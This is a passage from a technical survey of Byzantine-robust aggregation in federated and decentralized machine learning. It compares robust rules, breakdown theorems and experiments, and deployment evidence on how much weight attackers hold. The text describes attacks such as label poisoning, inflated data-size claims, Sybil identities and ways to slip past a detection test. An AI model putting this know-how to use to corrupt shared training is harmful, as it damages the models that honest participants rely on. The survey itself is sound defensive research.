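Attackers did more harm as 25% of the nodes, placed on the hubs, than as 30% placed at random. In a large scale-free network, the best-connected quarter of the nodes holds about half of all link ends and so makes up about half of a typical honest node's neighbours. With 128 nodes the share is somewhat lower, but it varies from node to node, and attackers outnumber honest neighbours around many of the honest nodes. The collapse at 25% therefore fits the familiar limit of one half if α is the attackers' share of a node's neighbours instead of their share of all nodes. These honest nodes drew their images from the same source, so the limit should not be much lower than that.

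The other type of network was a ring in which random links replaced some of the local ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues put an attacker at one end of each random link. When 27% of the nodes were attackers, accuracy was 78% for Krum and 80% for the geometric median, although the paper later gives more than 90% for the same case. When half were attackers, accuracy was at most 50%.

All these figures are averages over the honest nodes, so they can hide the complete failure of some nodes. An average of 87% could mean that every node lost eight points, or that about one node in eleven fell to chance accuracy while the others lost nothing.

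Attackers' share of the weight can also be smaller than their share of the workers. This is the case in Dahan and Levy's asynchronous runs with slow attackers, which the next table includes for comparison.

### Observed breaking points

| Source | Design | Attacker weight | Honest spread | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | MNIST, server, 10 honest nodes | 0.09 to 0.47 | one digit per node | mixing, then one of four rules | all fail above about 0.25 |
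| Allouah and colleagues | regression, server, 7 honest nodes | 0.30 | one data point per node | mixing, then trimmed mean | converges under four attacks |
| Li and colleagues | server, five attacks | below 0.5 | similar or different data | eight schemes | all weaker with different data; some fail without attackers |
| Dahan and Levy | image datasets, asynchronous server, 17 nodes | 0.30 of updates, 0.47 of nodes | similar data | weighted and unweighted medians | weighted medians more accurate |
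| He and colleagues | MNIST, two cliques, one link | 0 | five digits per clique | trimmed mean, geometric median, MOZI | about 50% accuracy |
| He and colleagues | MNIST, two cliques, one link | 0 | five digits per clique | clipped gossip | matches plain gossip |
| Gaucher and colleagues | MNIST, two cliques, 26 honest nodes | 1 to 11 attacking neighbours per node | moderately different data | four gossip rules | practical clipping most resilient |
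| Bhattacharya and colleagues | MNIST, scale-free network, 128 nodes | 0.30 of nodes, random positions | similar data | Krum | 87% accuracy |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | MNIST, scale-free network, 128 nodes | 0.25 of nodes, on the hubs | similar data | Krum, geometric median | 5% and 15% accuracy |

### Why experiments and theorems differ

Allouah and colleagues present their breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²) as the first formal explanation for failures near one quarter. The formula places the breakdown between three and four attackers in the MNIST sweep only if B² is between 1.5 and 2.3. They estimated G and B for this task from gradients at 101 points on a line between the trained model and a very distant one. But they considered only values of B² small enough for the theorem to allow a guarantee, and chose the pair of values that gave the smallest error bound, so their estimate can't confirm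 where the breakdown point lies.

The formula is also a poor fit for logistic regression because the gradient for one image is never longer than about 1.4 times the length of the image's pixel vector, whatever the model's parameters. This limits how much honest nodes can disagree, so a single finite G covers every setting of the model with B = 0, and the theorem puts the breakdown point at one half. Between one quarter and one half, the rules failed in practice but did not break down in the theorem's sense, because their error was still limited. That limit is too high to be useful, and Allouah and colleagues found that the bound based on a single G was extremely large on this task.

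One quarter is not a general breaking point either. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Chen, Zhang and Huang described earlier, a correctly set trimmed mean still did far better than guessing when exactly a quarter of the nodes were attackers, but the attack was cruder and the honest nodes' data differed less from one another.

The regression test differs from the theory in the opposite direction, because training survived where the guarantee had already ended. For convex losses, the guarantee of Allouah and colleagues requires

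κ(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1

where L_max is the steepest curvature of any honest node's loss and μ measures the curvature of their average. L_max is never smaller than μ, so κ must be at most 1/2. No rule can have a worst-case κ that low once attackers exceed a quarter of the nodes, and the test had three in ten. Four attacks failed to exploit this gap, but a fifth might succeed.

A second regression experiment, with 20 honest nodes and up to 19 attackers, compared the measured loss with the bound. The two curves had similar shapes, but when attackers made up more than a quarter of the nodes, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to their proof. They set κ to the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance observed under the four attacks. The plotted bound therefore applies only to those attacks, and others might exceed it.

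The gap is far wider for clipped gossip. On the wrap-around grid, where γ = 0.131, the proof by He and colleagues allows a neighbour attacker weight of only 0.0000017, tens of thousands of times smaller than the weight of an ordinary link. Clipped gossip still trained well there with two attackers. Most of this gap probably comes from the loose inequalities in the proof. But the spectral attack later disrupted clipped gossip on another network, so the earlier tests did not show that the method was safe.

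### What small image tasks leave unknown

A logistic regression model for MNIST has fewer than 8,000 parameters, while a large language model has billions. Extra parameters leave attackers more room for small shifts but can also reduce the spread among honest workers' updates, so size could help or hinder an attack. Experiments at one small size can't show which effect is stronger in a model a million times larger.

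The starting point may matter as much as the size. The networks in these experiments learn from scratch, so honest gradients are long and mostly agree in the early rounds. Organisations that fine-tune a large model together begin with one that already works well. From the first round, their gradients may be short compared with the spread among honest gradients, so a small shift could reverse the direction of an update. But fine-tuning takes fewer rounds, which gives attackers less time to accumulate damage.

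Accuracy on ten classes is a coarse measure of that damage. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Gaucher and colleagues, an attack could change the training loss without a matching change in test accuracy, especially under the dissensus and spectral attacks. A large model has many more abilities than a digit classifier, and attackers could ruin one that few honest nodes have data on while barely changing the average score.

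The breaking point also depends on how researchers divide the data. Giving each node one digit is an extreme case, and it makes nodes differ only in which classes they hold. But two hospitals that see the same diseases may use different scanners or label the same image differently. To find the breaking point of a real system, an operator would have to measure the honest spread on its own data and then simulate attacks at that spread.

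## Weaker attacks and added trust: what other assumptions allow

The impossibility proofs assume that attackers can send anything, that honest nodes can hold different data, and that the server can judge nodes only by their updates. Methods that assume one of these conditions doesn't hold can tolerate more attackers or end with a smaller error, but their guarantees don't apply to systems where it does.

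### Attackers that only mislabel their data

In label poisoning, attackers give their training data false labels, but their nodes still follow the training and averaging procedure correctly. For example, users who help train a social network's content filter can mark harmful posts as safe while the app on their phones computes and sends updates as designed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that, under such attacks, a weighted mean can do better than robust rules in a peer-to-peer network if the honest nodes' data differ enough.

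A false label can distort a gradient only so far. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the honest average. If attackers are a share α of the nodes, the mean of all gradients is off by at most αA. Training settles where that mean is zero, and the squared gradient of the honest loss there is at most α²A². For gossip with a weighted mean, Peng and colleagues prove an error of the same order:

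α²A²

The bound has no condition on α, so the error stays finite even if attackers outnumber honest nodes. It doesn't depend on the network's layout either. Gossip itself leaves the average over all nodes unchanged, so an attacker on a hub can't shift that average more than an attacker at the edge can.

For robust rules, let ξ be the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. The error is then at most of the order

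(ρ²/(1 − λ − 4ρ)² + β²) · ξ²

where ρ measures the rule's error relative to the honest spread around a node, λ how slowly the honest nodes reach agreement, and β how unequally the rule weights them in the long run. The proof requires λ < 1 and ρ < (1 − λ)/4. The best of these rules reach an error of the order δ_max²ξ², where δ_max is the largest share of attackers in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself.

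When honest data differ strongly, A and ξ are of similar size. In that case, Peng and colleagues give matching lower bounds for the weighted mean and for rules that always follow a unanimous honest majority, such as the trimmed mean. The mean has the better order when α is below δ_max, meaning that attackers are a smaller share of the network than of some honest node's neighbourhood. The mean can also do better where the robust rules have no guarantee, either because the honest nodes are disconnected without the attackers or because their network is sparse and δ_max is high. A poisoned node still passes on what it receives, so information can travel through it.

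Peng and colleagues recover, as a special case, an earlier result for training with a server. In that result, the mean has the same error, of order α²A², while robust rules have an error of order ρ²ξ² when ρ is small. For the trimmed mean, ρ is of order α/(1 − 2α), which grows without limit as the attackers' share α approaches one half.

In the impossibility section's example of ten phones, three reporting 1 and seven reporting 0, the mean has a smaller worst-case error than the median. The mean is 0.3, which is off by 0.30 if the three are attackers and by 0.13 if they are real solicitors. The median is 0, which is off by 0 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. The floor of 0.21 on the worst-case error still applies, because false labels can produce the same updates as unusual honest data. The new assumption only stops attackers from reporting 100 instead of 1. If the operator knew that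 honest phones all had similar data, the solicitors could not be real and the median would be the better choice.

The experiments follow this pattern. Peng and colleagues trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, using ten nodes, one of which reversed its labels, so that a 3 became a 6. They tried three networks:

- In a "two-castle" network, α was 1/10 and δ_max 1/9. When each node held different classes, the weighted mean was among the best rules. With milder differences, two rules that remove outliers did better.
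- In a line, the attacker separated the honest nodes. The weighted mean was best when each node held different classes, while the trimmed mean and the geometric median, among others, lost much of their accuracy.
- In a fan, the attacker had a link to all nine honest nodes, which otherwise formed a line, and δ_max was 1/3. The weighted mean was again best with different classes, but robust rules did better when all nodes had similar data.

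The fan is the most striking case. If its links have weight 1, the honest line has μ₂ = 0.12 while 2b is 2, so b and μ₂ could not support any guarantee against arbitrary attackers. The two-castle result is weaker evidence about the theory because the bounds leave out constant factors, which could easily outweigh the difference between 1/10 and 1/9.

All of this depends on attackers changing only labels. In softmax regression, the model used for MNIST here, the gradient grows with the pixel values, so an attacker that multiplies its pixels by a thousand can send a gradient about a thousand times as long. An attacker that rewrites its update can move the mean to any value. The weighted mean is therefore an option only where the operator controls the software and the inputs, and users control only the labels.

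### Giving nodes overlapping data

An operator that owns the training data can make honest updates more alike by assigning overlapping data to the nodes before training begins. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025), the server splits the data into M subsets and gives each node r of them, so that any two nodes have some in common. Each node computes a gradient for each of its subsets, divides it by the number of nodes that hold that subset, and sends the sum. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule to these coded gradients.

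Suppose four subsets have gradients 0, 0, 0 and 4. If each of four nodes holds one subset, three nodes send 0 and the fourth looks like an attacker. If each node holds three subsets, one node sends 0 and the others send 4/3. The average is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation falls from 1.73 to 0.58. If every node held all four subsets, they would all send 1.

Giving each node several data subsets reduces the spread among honest nodes, which lowers the error floor in the impossibility proofs. The floor reaches zero when every node holds all the data. With 100 nodes, 100 subsets and ten random subsets per node, the spread falls to about 0.30 times its original value, provided every subset has the same number of copies. At an attacker weight of 0.2, the worst error of the coordinate-wise median then falls from 1.29 to about 0.39 times the original standard deviation.

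The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues asks for far more overlap. If C is the rule's largest error relative to the largest honest deviation, and the subsets have similar numbers of copies, it requires roughly

C < 1 / (2√2 · (1 − r/M))

With the constants they list for two rules, every node must hold at least the following share of the whole dataset:

| Attacker weight α | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
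|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 94% |

In their tests, nodes held much less data. In a regression task with 100 nodes and 1,000 examples, each node had 40 examples, or 4%. With 10% attackers, training went almost as well as with none. Older coding methods that recover the exact gradient would have needed 110 examples per node. With 20% attackers, the method did better than a server that knew which nodes were attackers and ignored them, because ignoring a node also discards its data unless another node has a copy.

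On MNIST, each of 100 nodes held ten of 100 subsets, and 20% of the nodes were attackers. When every subset contained a single digit, the median with overlap did best, while the median without overlap did worse than the plain mean. All the attackers used sign flipping, so the tests don't show how well the method works against attacks that stay within the remaining spread.

The proof also draws the attackers at random in each round. Li and colleagues call this the strongest form of attack, because the server can't learn who the attackers are. But an adversary that chooses its nodes could take over every node that holds a particular subset of the data, removing that subset from training. Random allocation can lose data even without attackers. If each of 100 nodes holds 40 of 1,000 examples, chosen at random, about 17 examples end up on no node.

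More overlap requires more storage and computation. In the MNIST runs, each node stored ten subsets instead of one and computed ten gradients per round. The loss of privacy may matter more, because the server begins with all the data and hands out copies. This is acceptable in a company's own data centre but defeats the purpose of federated learning for hospitals or phones. If 20% of the nodes are attackers and ten random nodes hold each subset, about 89% of the subsets reach at least one attacker. Sending coded gradients doesn't protect privacy, since the attackers already have the raw examples.

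### Checking updates against trusted data

A server with some trusted examples can test what the nodes send. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, require only an honest server with such examples and one honest node. Each node trains the current model on its own data and returns the result. The server computes each returned model's loss on the trusted examples, splits the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages those in the low-loss group. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

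To see why the guarantee holds, let f be the true loss, f_S the loss on the trusted data, and Δ the largest difference between the two over all models. Suppose the server keeps only the model with the lowest f_S.

1. Its f_S is no higher than that of any honest model, whatever the attackers send.
2. It is therefore no higher than the average f_S of the honest models.
3. Changing from f_S to f costs at most Δ on each side, so the true loss of the chosen model is at most the average true loss of the honest models plus 2Δ.

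The result does not depend on the attackers' share of the nodes. They can make up 90% of them, because the server no longer relies on the updates alone to determine which explanation is right.

But this argument doesn't cover the method that Kritharakis and colleagues tested, because that method averages a group of models. It forms two groups by assigning each model to the lowest or the highest loss, whichever is closer to its own. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.5, four harmful ones have a loss of 5, and a tenth node sends a useless model with a loss of a million. The four harmful models are much closer to 0.5 than to a million, so they join the honest group and get 4/9 of the weight. Keeping only the best model would avoid this, but would use only one node's work per round.

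In the experiments, all ten nodes had similar data, and five of them became attackers in round 15 of 50. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the attack began, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Loss clustering | Coordinate-wise median | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 64.9 | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, sign flipping | 65.5 | 2.3 | 65.5 |
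| CIFAR-10, random noise | 64.9 | 14.2 | 65.4 |
| MNIST, none | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, false labels | 98.4 | 41.3 | 49.8 |
| MNIST, sign flipping | 98.4 | 10.0 | 98.3 |
| MNIST, random noise | 98.3 | 12.6 | 98.3 |

Loss clustering was the only one of these rules that withstood every attack. Multi-Krum performed equally well on CIFAR-10, although neither Multi-Krum nor the median has a guarantee when half the nodes are attackers. The attackers acted independently, and none tried to mislead the clustering.

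The trusted examples must have the same mix of data as all the honest nodes combined. Suppose a tenth of the honest messages are legal ones and the server's examples contain none. Two models can then have the same f_S even if their losses on legal messages are 1 and 11. Their true losses differ by 1, so Δ is at least 0.5, and the guarantee of 2Δ allows the server to pick the worse model. Attackers could ruin the model's performance on legal messages without affecting their score. Conversely, a model trained on an honest solicitor's messages may do badly on everyone else's and be placed in the high-loss group. Kritharakis and colleagues leave tests with different data to future work.

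The trusted sample also has to be large enough. The paper states that, under suitable assumptions, Δ is inversely proportional to the number of trusted examples, but the sampling error of an average loss normally shrinks only with the square root of that number. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the server had 5,000 trusted images, as many as each node had. A server with that much representative data could train a reasonably good model by itself, but the paper doesn't report how well that model would perform.

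### Learning the weights

Without trusted data, a server can ask the nodes to judge the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, whose run with ten nodes the first section mentioned, treats each node's weight as something to learn along with the model. Every round has two exchanges:

1. The nodes send gradients, and the server takes a provisional step with the current weights.
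2. The nodes report their loss and gradient at the provisional model.
3. The server raises the weight of nodes that report a low loss and whose first gradients agree with the weighted gradient at the provisional model. It then keeps the s largest weights, limits each to a cap t, and makes them add up to one.
4. The server takes the actual step with the new weights.

Choosing s, the number of nodes that can receive weight, and t, the cap on each node's weight, still requires an assumed bound on the number of attackers. With ten nodes and four expected attackers, the strictest setting is s = 6 and t = 1/6, which gives six nodes equal weight and excludes the rest. Learning unequal weights requires a higher cap, but at t = 0.25, four attackers that pass the selection could hold all of the weight.

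The server also has to trust the losses that nodes report. An attacker can always report zero, while an honest node with difficult data reports a high loss and gets less weight, so the solicitor is again at a disadvantage. The main resilience theorem covers false gradients, and a supplement extends it to false losses. The theorem also assumes that no attacker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server tries to ensure this by clipping gradients.

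These assumptions don't remove the error floor. The theorem's bound on the bias still contains the heterogeneity G. With ten nodes and four attackers, the bound is at least 7.3G even if every other source of error is zero, while the median's error can't exceed 2.24G at this attacker weight. The theorem's bound grows with the number of nodes and is at least 32G for 80 attackers among 200.

In experiments, the method did much better than this bound suggests. The main tests used 200 nodes, of which 10% to 40% were attackers. On CIFAR-10, with 40% attackers and data that differed moderately between nodes, the method reached 70.5% accuracy under false labels. The next best rule, Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with trimming, reached 62.2%. Bulyan's guarantee did not apply in this test because it requires that fewer than a quarter of the nodes be attackers. When the data differed greatly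 and attackers reversed their gradients, the method reached 59.4%, against 56.2% for the next best. It only matched the strongest alternatives against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, and the convergence proof requires the server to change them by ever smaller steps. An attacker could therefore behave well until the weights settle and then attack, when the server would be slow to reduce the attacker's weight.

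### Identifying attackers and cutting them off

A server or node that knew all the attackers could ignore them and train as if they didn't exist. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) aims to achieve this in a peer-to-peer network. The nodes train with an existing robust method for a while, then each node tests its neighbours once and cuts off those that fail. After that, the nodes use ordinary gossip with adjusted weights.

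For the test, every node splits a set of reserved examples in half and sends a gradient for each half. Its neighbour estimates the typical gradient with a robust rule and subtracts it from both. The node's score is the dot product of the two differences. An honest node's differences come from independent noise, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. An attacker with false data deviates in the same direction both times, which gives it a high positive score.

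This catches small shifts that distance-based rules miss. Suppose the model has a million parameters, the noise in each half has standard deviation 1, and the estimate of the typical gradient is exact. An honest node's score is then typically within a few thousand of zero. An attacker that shifts every parameter by 0.32 in both halves has an expected score of about 102,000.

The negative scores also provide the threshold. If few nodes score below −r, few honest nodes should score above r. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a node therefore used the smallest r for which the number of scores below −r was at most a fifth of the number above r. For example, six honest neighbours might score −2, −1.1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8, and four attackers 9, 10, 11 and 12. The threshold is then 1.1, because one score is below −1.1 and five are above 1.1. The node cuts off all four attackers and the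 honest neighbour that scored 1.8.

Losing a few honest links does little harm if the rest of the honest network stays connected. Zhang and colleagues prove that it very probably does in large random networks with enough links. Once all attackers are gone, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√(hK), where h is the number of honest nodes and K is the number of rounds. This is the same order as without attackers, and no permanent error remains.

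The method avoids the heterogeneity floor because it assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same source, so it treats any lasting deviation as proof of an attack. If the data differ, the solicitor's two gradients deviate in the same direction, his score is high, and his neighbours cut him off. The proofs also require that attackers make up fewer than half of the nodes, that the honest nodes are connected, and that each attacker's deviation is large compared with the noise.

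The method also assumes that attackers behave like nodes with bad data. An attacker that can send anything could defeat the test by sending one difference and then its opposite, which makes its score strongly negative. If the attacker that scored 9 does this and scores −20, its neighbour can no longer find a threshold below 20. At any lower value, there is at least one negative score and too few positive ones to offset it, so the node cuts off nobody. Attackers could also pass the test by sending honest gradients and attacking afterwards. The final phase has no robust rule, so a single remaining attacker would have as much power as it would against a plain mean.

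Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 150 nodes, where each pair was linked with probability one half. When 20% of the nodes were attackers, the method detected practically all of them on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They write that fewer than 20% of the cut-off neighbours were honest, but the share in their results ranges from 4% to 40%. Under the attack of Xie and colleagues on MNIST, adding the detection step raised the accuracy of iterative outlier scissors from 11% to 97%. BALANCE, a rule that filters neighbours by distance, reached 97% without the detection step.

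In a regression task, the test missed attackers whose data were close to the honest data. When attackers made up at least 30% of the nodes, it also cut off more honest neighbours and sometimes missed attackers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers may then outnumber honest neighbours around some nodes, in which case the robust estimate that the scores depend on can fail.

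## Evidence from deployed systems: who holds the weight

Whether attackers stay below an assumed bound depends on how a system admits nodes and weights them. Federated averaging usually relies on self-reported data sizes, so attackers can gain weight by overstating theirs. If 10 of 100 nodes are attackers and each claims nine times as much data as an honest node, they hold half of the weight instead of 10%.

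### Lies about data size

An attacker can also gain weight without making a conspicuous claim. In the simulations of *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, twenty nodes trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Honest nodes had 2,500 images each, while attackers had 100 each but claimed 2,500. Eight attackers therefore held 2.6% of the images and 40% of the weight.

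These attackers trained normally on their few images. Accuracy still fell by about 20% under Multi-Krum and FABA, a rule that discards the updates farthest from the mean. When eight attackers used false labels or reversed their updates instead, accuracy fell by only 2% to 5%. Those runs had just as few honest images, so missing data can't explain most of the larger drop. A more likely cause is that training on 100 images takes few steps and produces short updates. Short updates lie close together, and distance-based rules tend to keep updates with near neighbours.

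The simulations left out inflated claims, on the grounds that a server would notice them and could ask for proof. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested such claims against a server that doesn't check. In some runs, a single attacker claimed 10 million examples. On MNIST, where 100 nodes shared 60,000 images, this gave the attacker more than 99% of the weight. The plain mean, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all used the declared sizes as weights, and all three failed. Even the robust rules produced models less accurate than random guessing.

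### Capping the declared size

Portnoy and colleagues propose a cap on every declared size. The server chooses the largest share of nodes it expects to be attackers, say a tenth, and a limit on the share of weight they can have. It then sets the cap as high as possible while keeping the combined weight of the tenth of nodes with the largest sizes within that limit. If at most a tenth of the nodes are attackers, they can't exceed the limit, whatever sizes they declare.

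The next table shows the example with 90 honest nodes and 10 attackers under different caps. The last column gives the largest possible error of the coordinate-wise median, in honest standard deviations.

| Cap, as a multiple of the usual size | Largest attacker weight | Worst error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | close to 1 | unlimited |
| 9 | 0.50 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
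| 1 (equal weights) | 0.10 | 1.12 |

Portnoy and colleagues assumed in their experiments that attackers were 10% of the nodes and allowed them up to 50% of the weight. In the example, this limit would permit a cap of nine times the usual size, which is too high for the median. The two robust rules still withstood the attacks tested, in which attackers shifted their labels or sent back the server's model with its signs reversed. A more careful attack might have succeeded with that much weight.

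Without attackers, training with the cap was about as accurate as training with the full declared sizes. Ignoring data size altogether made models less accurate, especially with the median. But the cap can hurt an honest node with a lot of data. For example, a hospital with ten times the usual amount loses most of its influence under a cap of two, and if its patients are unusual, the model learns less about them. Portnoy and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cap affects fairness toward nodes with underrepresented data.

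Encryption makes a cap on weight harder to enforce. The secure averaging that Pillutla and colleagues use hides each node's update and weight from the server. The server could collect data sizes in advance and announce a cap, but it would need further proof that each node used the capped weight inside the encrypted average.

### How many phones an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on robust aggregation assumes far too many attackers. Published attacks assumed that an adversary controls up to 25% of the nodes, and defences were meant to withstand up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an adversary with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones.

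They put the realistic maximum much lower. An attacker that only corrupts the data on phones might reach 0.1% of the nodes, or a million Gboard phones. An attacker that manipulates the updates themselves has to break into each phone and stay there, so it might reach only 0.01%, or 100,000 phones.

The argument rests mainly on cost. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million and 250 million cost more than $6 billion. The adversary must also evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with access to that many phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule can protect against an attacker who does.

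Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated these limits from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones, and two of the four authors worked at Google. The estimates are plausible for an app with strong device checks but less informative about smaller apps, where the same budget buys an attacker a larger share of the phones.

The limits also concern phones, not weight. If a server accepts whatever amount of data each phone reports, 100,000 phones among a billion can obtain half of the weight by each reporting 10,000 times the usual amount. If the server caps the amount at twice the usual, they get 0.02%. A low share of compromised phones therefore guarantees a low attacker weight only if the server also limits the weight of each phone.

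If attackers really hold 0.01% of the weight, the unavoidable error from the impossibility proofs is small. When B = 0, the minimum error is 0.01G, where G is the honest spread, compared with 0.71G when attackers hold 25% of the weight. A server that samples few phones per round must still tolerate a higher attacker share in the rounds that happen to include an attacker.

### Why plain averaging still isn't safe

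Shejwalkar and colleagues report that in 2021 deployed applications used only plain averaging. Robust rules were less attractive partly because they need more computation. A round can involve up to 5,000 phones, and Krum compares every pair of updates, so a round of that size requires about 12.5 million comparisons of very long vectors. Some rules also lose accuracy. In a simulation with 1,000 nodes that held different data, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.9% for Krum.

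They also claim that plain averaging is highly robust at realistic attacker shares. Their simulations used FEMNIST (a collection of handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and a dataset of purchases. The table gives percentage accuracy with plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of nodes use false labels | 0.01% of nodes manipulate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
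| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(Elsewhere, the paper puts the losses on FEMNIST at about 5 points for false labels and 2 for manipulated updates.)

The last column is misleading evidence of robustness because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy each model reached during training. Against plain averaging, their attackers could multiply an update by up to 10²⁰. One such update destroys the model, and the researchers acknowledge that learning stops as soon as the server selects a single attacker. The FEMNIST runs selected 50 nodes in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of the nodes are attackers, the server has about a 92% chance of selecting at least one during training.

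The column therefore mostly shows how far training got before an attacker appeared. An operator who tested every model could keep the best one, but would have to remove the attacker before continuing training. Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. With 5,000 phones per round and the same attacker share, about 39% of rounds contain at least one.

The simulations better support a weaker claim, that defences requiring little computation are enough when attackers are this rare. Norm-bounding shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages all the updates, which takes hardly more computation than a plain mean. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at the realistic shares reduce accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In a longer test, 0.1% of the nodes manipulated their updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with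 norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting how much data each phone may train on. More mislabelled examples mean more training steps and a larger update, so the limit weakens attackers even when the server gives every phone equal weight. The app can enforce the limit against users who feed it false data without modifying it, but someone who has broken into the phone can ignore the limit.

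### Federations with few members

A federation of hospitals or banks is different, because one member can hold a large share of the weight. The Danish patient registry used in *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* has the following numbers of patients per region:

| Region | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Denmark | 2,530 | 26.2% |
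| Capital Region | 2,415 | 25.0% |
| Central Denmark | 2,220 | 23.0% |
| Zealand | 1,550 | 16.1% |
| North Denmark | 933 | 9.7% |

If a server weighted the regions by number of patients, a median could withstand any one of them but not the two largest together, which have 51% of the weight. Equal weights would reduce the largest share to 20%, the lowest any cap could achieve with five regions. The same study's second dataset had 46,570 people in 27 countries. The largest country had 2,933 of them, or 6.3%, so it would take at least eight countries to reach half.

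Not all other medical federations publish sample counts per site, but the largest share of the weight must be at least one divided by the number of sites. In *FedMann*, two sites trained a model on the treatment of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and a coordinating site weighted them by sample size. One site must have had at least half of the weight. If that site were malicious, no aggregation rule could protect the other without outside information.

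*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes three sites, so the largest had at least a third of the weight. Longer training improved the model at some sites and made it worse at others, which suggests that the honest sites' data differed. If an attacker holds one third of the weight, the limit of 1/(2 + B²) rules out a guarantee when B² is 1 or more.

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* describes training on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The six hospitals in the Southeast had 7,302 of these patients, an average of 1,217 each, so at least one hospital had 7% or more of the total. Based on the regional totals alone, one hospital could have had almost 43%. *OpenFL* describes a much larger federation of 71 clinical sites working on brain tumours, where equal weights would give each site only 1.4%.

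The next table shows how much damage the largest member could do to a weighted median. Errors are again in honest standard deviations.

| Data | Sites | Largest share of the data or weight | Worst error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 71 | at least 1.4% | at least 1.01 |
| Survey of 27 countries | 27 | 6.3% | 1.07 |
| COVID-19, Brazil | 21 | between 7% and 43% | between 1.08 and 2.65 |
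| Danish registry | 5 | 26% | 1.45 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 3 | at least 33% | at least 1.73 |
| Multiple myeloma | 2 | at least 50% | unlimited |

Giving every site the same weight can make predictions worse. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, eleven Austrian hospital networks combined their models' predictions of delirium. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.794, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The best weights based on each site's data gave 0.843, and a model trained on all the data in one place reached 0.855. The networks averaged predictions rather than updates, so the loss from equal weights might be different in federated training.

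Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such federations because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would need lasting access to a hospital's or bank's systems. They therefore simulated only the case in which customers or patients supply false data to honest organisations. In their simulations with 50 organisations, the false data had no effect even on a plain mean of the updates.

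Their argument about how likely an attack is may well be right, but it doesn't limit the damage if one happens, and a contract can't prevent a faulty scanner or a mistake in converting labels. If 50 organisations had equal weight, a fault in one would affect 2% of the total weight, whereas a fault in Southern Denmark's data would affect 26%.

### Fake identities

All bounds on the number of attackers assume that one adversary can't pose as multiple nodes. If it can, it can add fake nodes until it holds whatever share of the weight it wants, which is called a Sybil attack. Caps on data size don't prevent this. With 90 honest nodes and a cap at twice the usual size, an adversary needs 45 fake nodes to get half of the weight.

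The low estimates for phones depend on excluding such attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems have adequate protection, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, more than five times the number of Gboard installations. An account is easier to fake than a phone that passes a device check, but with so many fake accounts, the number of accounts alone is a poor measure of the number of people.

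A group of hospitals can solve the problem by checking each applicant, but an open network, where anyone with suitable hardware can help train a model, has no list of approved members. He et al. call truly decentralised solutions challenging and mention two approaches, blockchains and proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different person. Proof of personhood limits each person to one account, but an adversary could still pay people to lend it theirs.

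An open network could instead tie weight to something that an adversary can't multiply by creating accounts:

- With stake, a node's weight depends on the money it deposits. Splitting a deposit among a thousand accounts gains nothing.
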